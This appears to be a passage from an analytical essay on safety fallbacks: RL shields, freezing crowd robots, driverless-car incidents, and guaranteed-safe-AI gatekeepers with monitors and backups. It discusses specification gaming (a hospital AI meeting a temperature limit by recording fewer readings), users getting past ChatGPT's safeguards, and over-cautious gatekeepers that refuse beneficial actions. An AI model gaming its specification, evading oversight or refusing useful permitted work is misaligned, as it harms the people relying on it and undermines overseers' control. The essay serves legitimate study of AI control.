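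Returning control too early is also a problem because the machine may keep switching between controllers, which wears out its moving parts and makes the ride unpleasant. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a safe course. Hobbs and colleagues mention other systems that wait for a person to supervise a computer reset. Such a system can stay in backup mode indefinitely.

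### Shields for agents that learn

Reinforcement learning has a similar device called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing it either before the learning agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses.

Designers can build a shield by treating the task as a game against the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that avoids danger forever, whatever the environment does. Every safe state therefore has at least one action that leads only to other safe states, and the shield permits all such actions. This can interfere less than switching to a single fixed backup.

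A shield may even help the agent with its task. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one in a grid world where an adversary tries to catch the agent. Because the shield allowed for the worst the adversary could do, the agent could concentrate on the task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

These shields require a model of the environment, and several recent designs try to learn what they need from data. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from the agent's experience and by default updates it every 1,000 episodes. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) proposes a new safe set using one dataset and certifies it using another. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) limits expected harm during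 training, but the limit depends on how accurately the system has learned to predict the harm its backup would cause.

A shield can keep an agent safe without making it useful, as an experiment with cruise control shows. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, simulated a car that had to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. They proved which actions were safe and let a learning agent choose among them, then compared it with an agent that could choose anything. After 100,000 training steps, they tested both from the same 12,848 starting positions:

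| Outcome | Only proven actions | Any action |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the car ahead | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed properly | 473 | 72 |

The restricted agent never crashed, but it followed the car ahead properly from fewer than 4% of the starting positions. Fulton and Platzer point out that a car that always drops further back meets their safety condition. The restriction probably wasn't the main cause of the failure, since the unrestricted agent followed properly even less often. Both agents used a very simple learning method.

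*Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) adds a separate proof of progress for a self-driving vehicle and reports tests in simulation and on two physical tracks with a scaled-down vehicle. It leaves moving obstacles to future work. These make progress much harder to guarantee because they can block the road for any length of time.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the designers assumed that the car could brake at 8 m/s², but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². If it begins to brake 25 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 14 m/s. The designers' induction is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the car has on a wet road.

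Fulton and Platzer's system checks for such errors while it runs. At each step, a monitor compares the latest observed change with what the model allows. If they agree, the agent may choose only among the proven actions. If they don't, it may choose any action, including those the model counts as unsafe, because the proof that the "safe" actions are safe no longer applies once the model has failed. A proof that a backup is safe also stops applying if it depends on the same model.

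The system has no safety guarantee in this second mode. Fulton and Platzer tested it by moving the two cars closer together at random in 5% of steps. After 100,000 training steps, the agent with the monitor crashed from 5 starting positions and the unrestricted agent from 10,561. They also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that the model describes correctly. At the highest of three levels of disturbance, 34 starting positions led to a crash with this reward, compared with 41 without it.

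Fulton and Platzer's later method, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), starts the agent with a list of possible models and allows only actions that are safe under every model still on the list. The agent removes any model that an observation contradicts. No observation can contradict the true model, so if it is on the list at the start, it stays there and every action the agent takes is safe.

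If the car in the braking example had one model for a dry road and another for a wet one, it would at first need 60 m clear. A short test of the brakes could rule out the wet road, and the car would then need only 35 m. Fulton and Platzer's agent can deliberately look for such tests. They prove that the agent will almost surely eliminate every wrong model eventually, if it always has a safe action that would expose each one and keeps trying such actions. In another cruise-control simulation, where the strength of the car's response varied between episodes, the new method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while their earlier method had 204. The new method also earned more reward.

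The guarantee requires every state to have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models. A longer list of models is more likely to include the true one, but it also leaves the agent with fewer permitted actions, and possibly none.

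## Robots and driverless cars that stop when unsure

A robot that moves only when it expects no collision can easily run out of permitted actions in a crowd, because pedestrians may step in any direction. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this as the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the robot's planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Such robots estimate probabilities instead of proving theorems, but they can get stuck much as a proof-based agent does, because they also require each action to pass a test and use a fallback when none passes.

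### Why better predictions are not enough

Part of the problem is that a robot's predictions get less precise the further ahead it predicts. Suppose a pedestrian's velocity may differ from the robot's estimate by up to 0.5 m/s in any direction. After 2 seconds she could be anywhere in a circle of about 3 m², and after 4 seconds the circle grows to about 13 m². If there is one person for every 10 m² of floor, the 4-second circles have a larger total area than the room. The robot may find no path between them, even though the people take up little of the floor.

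*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion. The obvious remedy is to predict each person's path more precisely. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, accepts that this works in sparse crowds but argues that it fails in dense ones, even if the predictions are perfect. Suppose the robot chooses the path r with the lowest expected cost,

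J(r) = E[ c(r, f₁, ..., fₙ) ].

Here fᵢ is the path of person i, and the cost c combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. If the robot knows all the other paths in advance, no averaging is needed and J(r) is c(r, f₁, ..., fₙ). Each additional person leaves less of the floor free for the robot, so the cost of the best route never falls as the crowd grows, and eventually every route involves a collision.

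If a robot predicts that a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards it will all walk straight on, it finds no gap and has to go round them. But the people would probably move apart to let it through. The "perfect" predictions in Trautman's argument correctly predict only where people would go if the robot had no effect on them. A prediction that included their reaction to the robot would show the gap.

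In 2010, Trautman and Krause wrote that individual predictions and their uncertainty "have little to do with" freezing. That seems too strong, since Trautman's own argument implies that better predictions prevent freezing until the crowd reaches a certain density.

### Expecting people to make room

A robot could plan on the assumption that everyone will get out of its way, but Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. His planner instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, and combines them:

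p(r, f₁, ..., fₙ) = (1/Z) ψ(r, f₁, ..., fₙ) p(r) p(f₁) ⋯ p(fₙ).

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new element is ψ, which multiplies together one factor for every pair of agents at every time step:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance between the two agents, h sets how much space they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 m, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place and about 0.87 if they are 1 m apart. Combinations of paths that lead to collisions become very unlikely, and those in which everyone moves aside a little become more likely by comparison. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own part of it. It replans about ten times a second, so if somebody refuses to make room, the observations soon outweigh the expectation and the robot goes round.

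Trautman tested the planner in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 m at no more than 0.3 m/s, and he counted a run as unsafe if he had to stop the robot to prevent a collision. A planner that allowed for several possible destinations but predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The cooperative planner, which also allowed for several destinations, was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. A cruder version that expected cooperation but did not allow for several destinations was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. Modelling cooperation therefore helped more than improving the individual predictions.

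Many of the unsafe runs resulted from caution. The planner that ignored cooperation found no safe path through the crowd, so it often sent the robot slowly along the edge of the room, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid the walls.

Trautman also tested a simpler planner that behaves more like an agent with an action condition. It chose the fastest speed up to 0.3 m/s with an estimated collision probability below 0.3, and stopped if none qualified. In a dense crowd this robot hardly moved until people left, and it could not make progress at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. Trautman notes that people find a stationary robot hard to interpret, because it might be waiting for them or switched off. The cooperative robot kept turning on the spot to look for a way through, which made its intentions clearer.

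At most densities, the cooperative planner was nearly as fast as a person steering the robot by remote control, but above 0.8 people per square metre it too consistently failed. The safety results also depend on the judgement of Trautman, who designed the planner and decided when to stop the robot. He walked within a few metres of the robot throughout, and acknowledges that this probably influenced the crowd.

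### Do people cooperate?

More recent evidence supports Trautman's doubts about individual predictions but also raises doubts about his remedy. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people worked in pairs to build block towers in a 3.5 m × 3.5 m area while a robot drove between their tables. The researchers compared five versions of the robot that differed only in how they predicted people's movements. More accurate predictions did not make the human-robot team more productive, and were associated with slightly lower productivity at both test sites.

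Two of the versions modelled how people and robots respond to each other. Neither made the team as productive as a robot that ignored people, though that robot probably benefited from a speed limit of 0.3 m/s. People also did less than the robot to avoid collisions. In Toulouse, where the robot weighed 227 kg, they cooperated slightly. In Michigan, where it weighed 24.5 kg, their movements on average made a collision slightly more likely. They often ignored the smaller robot and reached around it, and it sometimes got stuck beside a table. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the robots' size mattered, but they can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the sites.

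A robot can also try to avoid places where it might freeze. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method that identifies these places from pedestrians' predicted movements and steers the robot around them, without assuming that anyone will cooperate. The method is designed to reduce freezing at densities up to 1 person per square metre.

Several teams have reported successful tests in public places since then. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) crossed part of a busy science museum 20 times without colliding or freezing, often with about ten people in its way. A supervisor held its handle throughout, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026), a robot travelled 109 m through a shopping mall and also got past people who kept blocking its path at an outdoor gym. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction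 Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a run among pedestrians in an exhibition hall and acknowledges that larger field studies are needed.

These tests are evidence that a robot can get through a crowd, but they don't guarantee its performance. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds neither report controlled densities nor test densities higher than those used in development. A robot that never froze in those demonstrations might still freeze in a denser crowd.

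### A following distance based on reasonable behaviour

A car on a motorway can't rule out every collision, because a driver in the next lane could swerve into it at any moment. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) observe that a car required to avoid all such situations would never leave the parking lot. They propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead, a set of rules intended to guarantee that a car never causes an accident, though others may still crash into it. They base it on the legal duty of care, under which drivers must allow for reasonable mistakes by others but not for everything that is physically possible.

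The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The minimum safe gap is the one Pek and Althoff use, plus an allowance for the rear car speeding up before it brakes. If the rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or 0 if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, and b is the least braking it will then apply. B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

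Let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m.

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car has half a second to react and must then brake at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start again until the gap is safe. An induction like the one for the car that always keeps a proven braking plan shows that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion, to prove that no collisions occur in motion along a lane.

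The limit B makes the rule usable in traffic. Without it, the rear car would have to allow for a front car that stops instantly. The last term, the front car's stopping distance, would disappear, and the required gap would grow from 22 m to 47 m. If each car is 5 m long, a lane carries about 2,700 cars an hour with 22 m gaps and about 1,400 with 47 m gaps. The rule also rarely keeps a stopped car from moving. When both cars have stopped, the formula requires a gap of only 0.33 m before the rear car may move.

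Changing lanes requires similar assumptions. A very cautious car would change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust their speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this rule because the car would block traffic while it waited for a big enough gap. RSS still forbids reckless cutting in, but it lets the car expect other drivers to make reasonable adjustments. Like Trautman's robot, the car can move because it assumes people will respond to it.

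The guarantee stops applying when somebody behaves unreasonably. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. It stops after 20 m, which leaves the rear car 42 m to stop. In the worst case the rear car needs 47 m, so it hits the front car at nearly 8 m/s. A larger B would cover this case but require a longer gap on every journey. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine both how often the assumptions fail and how well traffic flows.

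The proof also assumes the car's measurements are correct. To limit sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose overlapping sensor systems and statistical tests, with a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving. If all road users stayed within the assumptions and followed the rules, there would be no accidents, but RSS doesn't guarantee that they would reach their destinations.

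### Waymo cars in a power cut

When a driverless car can't continue normally, its usual fallback is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop called a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that this term is misleading, because the industry standard that defines it doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible. Two incidents in San Francisco show how much the effect of such a fallback depends on the situation. Because the cars acted on confirmation rules and estimates rather than proofs, the incidents are evidence about fallbacks, not incompleteness.

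On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car may first ask remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the staff advise the car but don't drive it. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure.

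Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but as the outage continued into the evening, they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later public hearing, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled. They stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

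City dispatchers trying to get the cars moved called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and emergency workers once waited 53 minutes on hold (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo eventually suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park.

A single car that waits at a junction for advice does little harm. The power cut triggered this fallback in many cars at once, which also made each car wait longer. Suppose each request takes a minute to answer and 50 people are on duty. They can answer 50 simultaneous requests in a minute, but 1,500 would take them half an hour. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society says that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving them in a particular order. That is hard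 to arrange if the company treats each car as independent.

Koopman saw the incident as an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. This seems right about the company's slow response, but the confirmation rule was also part of the cars' design. Waymo says it introduced the rule out of caution during early deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. The company is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce confirmation requests, but it leaves more decisions to the cars.

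### The Cruise car that pulled over

A driverless car can also do harm by moving when it should stay still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph, and stopped with her underneath.

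About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over. This was its fallback after certain collisions, meant to get it out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because its software detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The car pulled over because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software also misjudged where the woman and the car were (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). One of the car's cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging her by then.

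A requirement for proof would not by itself have prevented this. If the car's world model included a side impact but nobody under the car, the car could have had a valid proof that pulling over was safe. The register agent makes the same kind of mistake when it has a false axiom about what the second register stores.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its cars. The US road safety regulator's recall notice, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (NHTSA, 2023), describes the defect as an improper attempt to move to the side of the road after a crash. With the new software, cars stay where they are in similar cases (Krisher, Associated Press, 2023). California had already suspended Cruise's permits after the company failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging.

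Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. He also recommends waiting briefly while remote staff assess the situation. He thinks Cruise's designers may have chosen a quick pullover because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. The regulator had opened an investigation in December 2022 into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024)). Waiting for staff would probably have kept the car from dragging the woman, since they could see and hear the collision. But the wait is short only if staff are free to answer, and they were not free during the San Francisco power cut.

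## Guaranteed safe AI and its fallback policies

Cruise could correct its cars' fallback after one crash exposed the fault. Developers may not get that chance with an AI system that runs a power grid or designs new molecules, because its first serious mistake could affect millions of people. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of such systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee beforehand, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must.

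Proponents of guaranteed safe AI doubt that testing alone can guarantee safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The proponents draw a comparison with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

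A guaranteed safe system surrounds an AI with three components:

- The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what may happen next. Where the designers know the odds, it gives probabilities. Where they don't, it gives a range of possibilities without probabilities.
- The specification assigns a score between 0 and 1 to the AI's policy in that world model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
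- The verifier calculates the score or proves limits on it.

If π is the policy, m the world model and φ the specification, a typical requirement is

φ(π, m) ≥ 0.999.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can prove enough about what it does. Designers may verify the whole policy in advance or check each output before it takes effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee:

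| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard and randomised ones |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a limit on how much it has missed so far |
| 9 | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
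| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. Levels 6 and 7 give no limit on the error at any particular time, much as the promise that somebody will eventually press the button sets no deadline.

A level 9 guarantee can cover an endless future if the verifier has a suitable certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check. Suppose a grid's spare capacity rises by 1 MW each minute with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 MW with probability 0.4. The danger is that it reaches 0. For a reserve of x, let B(x) = (2/3)ˣ. Then:

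1. B is never negative, and it equals 1 when the reserve runs out.
2. 0.6 B(x + 1) + 0.4 B(x − 1) = B(x), so B stays the same on average.

If the reserve ran out with probability p, the average of B would be at least p. The average never exceeds its starting value, so p is at most that value. If the reserve starts at 20 MW, the chance of ever running out is at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. An AI could search for certificates of this kind while a small, trusted program checked them.

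### One proposal on a power grid

Suppose an AI controls a battery on a line that can carry 100 MW. The line now carries 80 MW, and the AI proposes to draw another 12 MW to charge the battery for the next ten minutes. In the world model, other demand may rise by any amount from 0 to 5 MW, with no probabilities assigned to those amounts, plus a normally distributed fluctuation with a standard deviation of 1 MW. The specification limits the chance of an overload to 1 in 1,000.

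The verifier checks the worst case, in which the line carries 80 + 12 + 5 = 97 MW. The remaining margin is three standard deviations, and the proposal fails because the fluctuation exceeds that margin with a probability of 0.00135.

The AI can try again with 11 MW. The margin is now four standard deviations, which lowers the chance of an overload to about 0.00003, so the proposal passes. If the AI has no acceptable proposal when the ten minutes begin, a backup controller takes over and leaves the battery idle.

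While the battery charges, a monitor compares measurements with the world model. Suppose other demand rises by 7 MW. The line then carries 98 MW, so nothing has gone wrong yet, but the proof assumed a rise of at most 5 MW. The monitor hands control to the backup, which stops charging and reduces the line's load to 87 MW.

A backup helps little here if its own proof assumes the same 5 MW limit. In an example about driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give the backup a separate world model with weaker assumptions and a more limited specification. The battery's backup could allow for a rise of 15 MW, because an idle battery leaves much more room on the line.

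They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000.

This safety guarantee, like the one for the parked car, holds even if the AI never proposes anything, but then the town's battery goes unused.

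### The gatekeeper in ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into developing such systems. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Advanced general-purpose models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify.

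As in the Simplex architecture, a backup policy takes over when verification of the main policy fails. Dalrymple wanted the backup to have a stronger guarantee that holds in more situations, and accepted that it would perform worse.

His example of a specification limits the harm that the AI causes compared with doing nothing:

P(someone is injured, but would not have been if the AI had done nothing) ≤ δ.

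An AI that does nothing always passes. The same person can't be both injured and uninjured in the same circumstances, so the probability is 0 whatever the world model contains. A passive fallback is therefore very easy to certify, but only because the formula doesn't count anyone who gets hurt when the AI fails to act.

Dalrymple did want the AI to be useful. One of the programme's goals was a controller with a proof of its safety limits and experimental evidence that it outperformed uncertified controllers in simulation. He also used a rough model to estimate how useful such systems would have to be for governments and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside them. The systems would need to deliver more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value in the meantime, and make it safe to remove the restriction in under 15 years.

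### From power grids to cybersecurity

In April 2025, nine teams were preparing applications for the programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Seven months later, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that training went to software tools for modelling and proof.

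ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. The programme had aimed to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than open access to a general chatbot. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says that this aim relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might stay out of open circulation, which rapid progress had falsified.

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and wrote a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which ARIA published in May 2026. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and concentrates on making society more resilient. She keeps the combination of main controller, monitor and backup as a possible later application, and performance is now one of the properties to certify.

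The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027. The results ARIA highlights from the earlier work on physical systems are mostly groundwork. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described, which is useful but still far from having a gatekeeper control deliveries.

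The move to cybersecurity also changes the fallback, which is now to keep the old software if nobody can prove that its replacement is secure. ARIA warns in its call for cybersecurity proposals that AI is making it much easier to find and exploit weaknesses in existing software. Keeping the old software therefore gets riskier over time, even if its code doesn't change.

### Proofs that reach down to the hardware

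Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had made a more ambitious proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, each proven from the laws of physics to work as specified. They would then combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. The hardware would also reveal any failure or tampering.

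They include the hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting its physical weaknesses. For example, an attacker who disturbs the memory could make the register agent's axioms false without changing the program or its proof.

Some of the proposed products need only a simple specification. They include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and an AI chip that works only in permitted places or for a limited time. The time-limited chip switches off by default, so nobody has to prove first that the AI running on it is dangerous.

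Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks with ordinary programs where possible. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. An automated method extracted Python code from it, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. He calls this a toy example, but he would still outlaw artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, much as the law forbids selling drugs without them. Such a law would apply the action condition to a whole society, and the fallback would be to go without the technology.

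### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology. The speaker says that about 40% of RNA is unknown, and that some of the proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

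How serious this is depends on the claim being proved. Engineers need a model of the machine to prove that a DNA synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list, but they need a model of the human body to prove that no sequence it accepts could ever cause a disease. The first proof would be valuable even if no one could produce the second for centuries.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

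The second reply seems weak. An attacker needs only one plan that works, and can correct mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every way an approved action could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because this depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure. The last reply is right, but a strict rule still has a drawback. A gatekeeper that finds a gap in the evidence must refuse, even where a developer who relies on tests could release the system.

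In a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a co-author of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. The commenter expects that within a decade adversaries will be much more powerful and AI will be much better at mathematics. This is a good reason to expect more verified software and hardware, where people wrote the rules. Better mathematics helps less with biology, where the missing facts come from experiments.

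### Harms that the specification omits

The specification for the battery mentions only overloads, so an AI could satisfy it while charging the battery in a way that starts a fire. Adding a rule about fires is easy once somebody has thought of it. Adding a rule against "harm" in general is harder, because whether a chatbot's advice harms someone may depend on details of that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases.

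Designers often use something measurable in place of what they care about, and this substitute can fail when an AI optimises for it. For example, a hospital's AI that must keep every recorded temperature below 39 °C can comply by treating the patients or by recording fewer temperatures.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification for a whole system can be simpler than one for its parts. Engineers can require a car not to hit anyone without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. AI could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results. They also require that a system be able, at least in theory, to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. They add that most other approaches need a formal statement of the goal too. That is a fair defence against critics who prefer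 those approaches, but it doesn't make any specification more complete.

*Accountable partial understanding* (October 2026) argues that the limits of a proof are part of its value, because a proof about a stated property, under stated assumptions, lets people inspect exactly what the evidence covers. But people can inspect only what someone wrote down, and nobody wrote down the omitted fire hazard. Ammann expects this kind of checking to become the main job for humans as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA's plans include tools that show people hidden assumptions and awkward cases, and procedures for those affected to discuss acceptable risks.

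Designers could also protect against unlisted harms with a broad restriction, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. But few people would buy a battery controller that met this requirement.

### Caution that blocks useful actions

Suppose the designers of the battery system are less sure about demand and allow for a rise of up to 20 MW. The load on the line could then reach 100 MW before any fluctuation, and the worst-case chance of an overload is 50% even if the battery stays idle. Neither a proposal to charge the battery nor the idle backup can pass. The only acceptable action is to discharge the battery enough to take more than 3 MW off the line, which is impossible if the battery is empty. The robot that predicted ever larger circles around pedestrians was also left with no acceptable action.

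People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety under all of them. If the set includes everything a person could do, it includes sabotage, and very little will pass verification. A smaller set lets more pass, but someone must justify excluding the other behaviours. The designers of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety had to do this for their limit on how hard the car in front may brake.

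Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining precise models of machinery with looser models of people. Dalrymple's thesis also restricted early applications to problems that experts already understand, that are difficult because they have many interacting parts, and in which small errors in the starting conditions don't ruin the prediction. These restrictions make proof more realistic, but they exclude much of the work people want a general AI to do, such as advising a patient or negotiating a contract.

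A specification that compares the AI's actions with doing nothing can block good actions even when the world model is perfect. Suppose that, without intervention, there is a 10% chance of a blackout that injures people in the north of a city. The AI could reduce this to 1% by switching some circuits, but with a 0.5% chance of injuring somebody in the south who would otherwise have been safe. If δ, the maximum allowed chance of causing such an injury, is 0.1%, the gatekeeper rejects the switch, although it would make injuries far less likely overall. Some people would defend the refusal because they think it is wrong to endanger one person to protect another, but a grid operator would probably make the switch.

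*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified tools but argues that building them in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the expense falls over time because developers can reuse specifications and proof methods for later systems. Reuse makes each approval less expensive, but it does not lead the gatekeeper to approve the actions it still refuses.

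### Stopping a system that people rely on

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a gatekeeper can't simply disconnect an AI that is driving a car, and they want every such system to have a backup suited to its job. They separately define an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and another action would have led to a better one. Whether a specification treats a shutdown as harmful therefore depends on the choice of default.

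Suppose an AI controls a patient's medicine pump. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patient's condition is 0.9 with the pump running and 0.2 if it stops. Stopping the pump counts as harm if the default is normal treatment (0.9), but not if the default is life without the AI (0.2). The 0.2 figure may be too low from the start if nurses would otherwise have given the medicine by hand. It may also become accurate for a bad reason, if the hospital stops employing those nurses because it has the pump.

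One of Dalrymple's criteria for an early application was that people already had another way of doing the job. He wanted a standard for comparison, but the old method can also serve as a backup, as long as somebody maintains the equipment and practises using it. That upkeep gets harder to justify the longer the AI works well.

Several backups that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. Suppose 1,000 batteries are each supplying 1 MW when a heatwave pushes demand above the range covered by any of their world models. If every monitor switches its battery to an idle backup, the grid loses 1,000 MW, about the output of a large power station, when it needs the power most. Something similar happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. Designers would have to verify the backups as a group to rule this out, using a world model in which they can all take over at once.

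### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, the labour of finding proofs was reason enough to doubt these proposals. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article from ARIA, estimates that seL4, a verified operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

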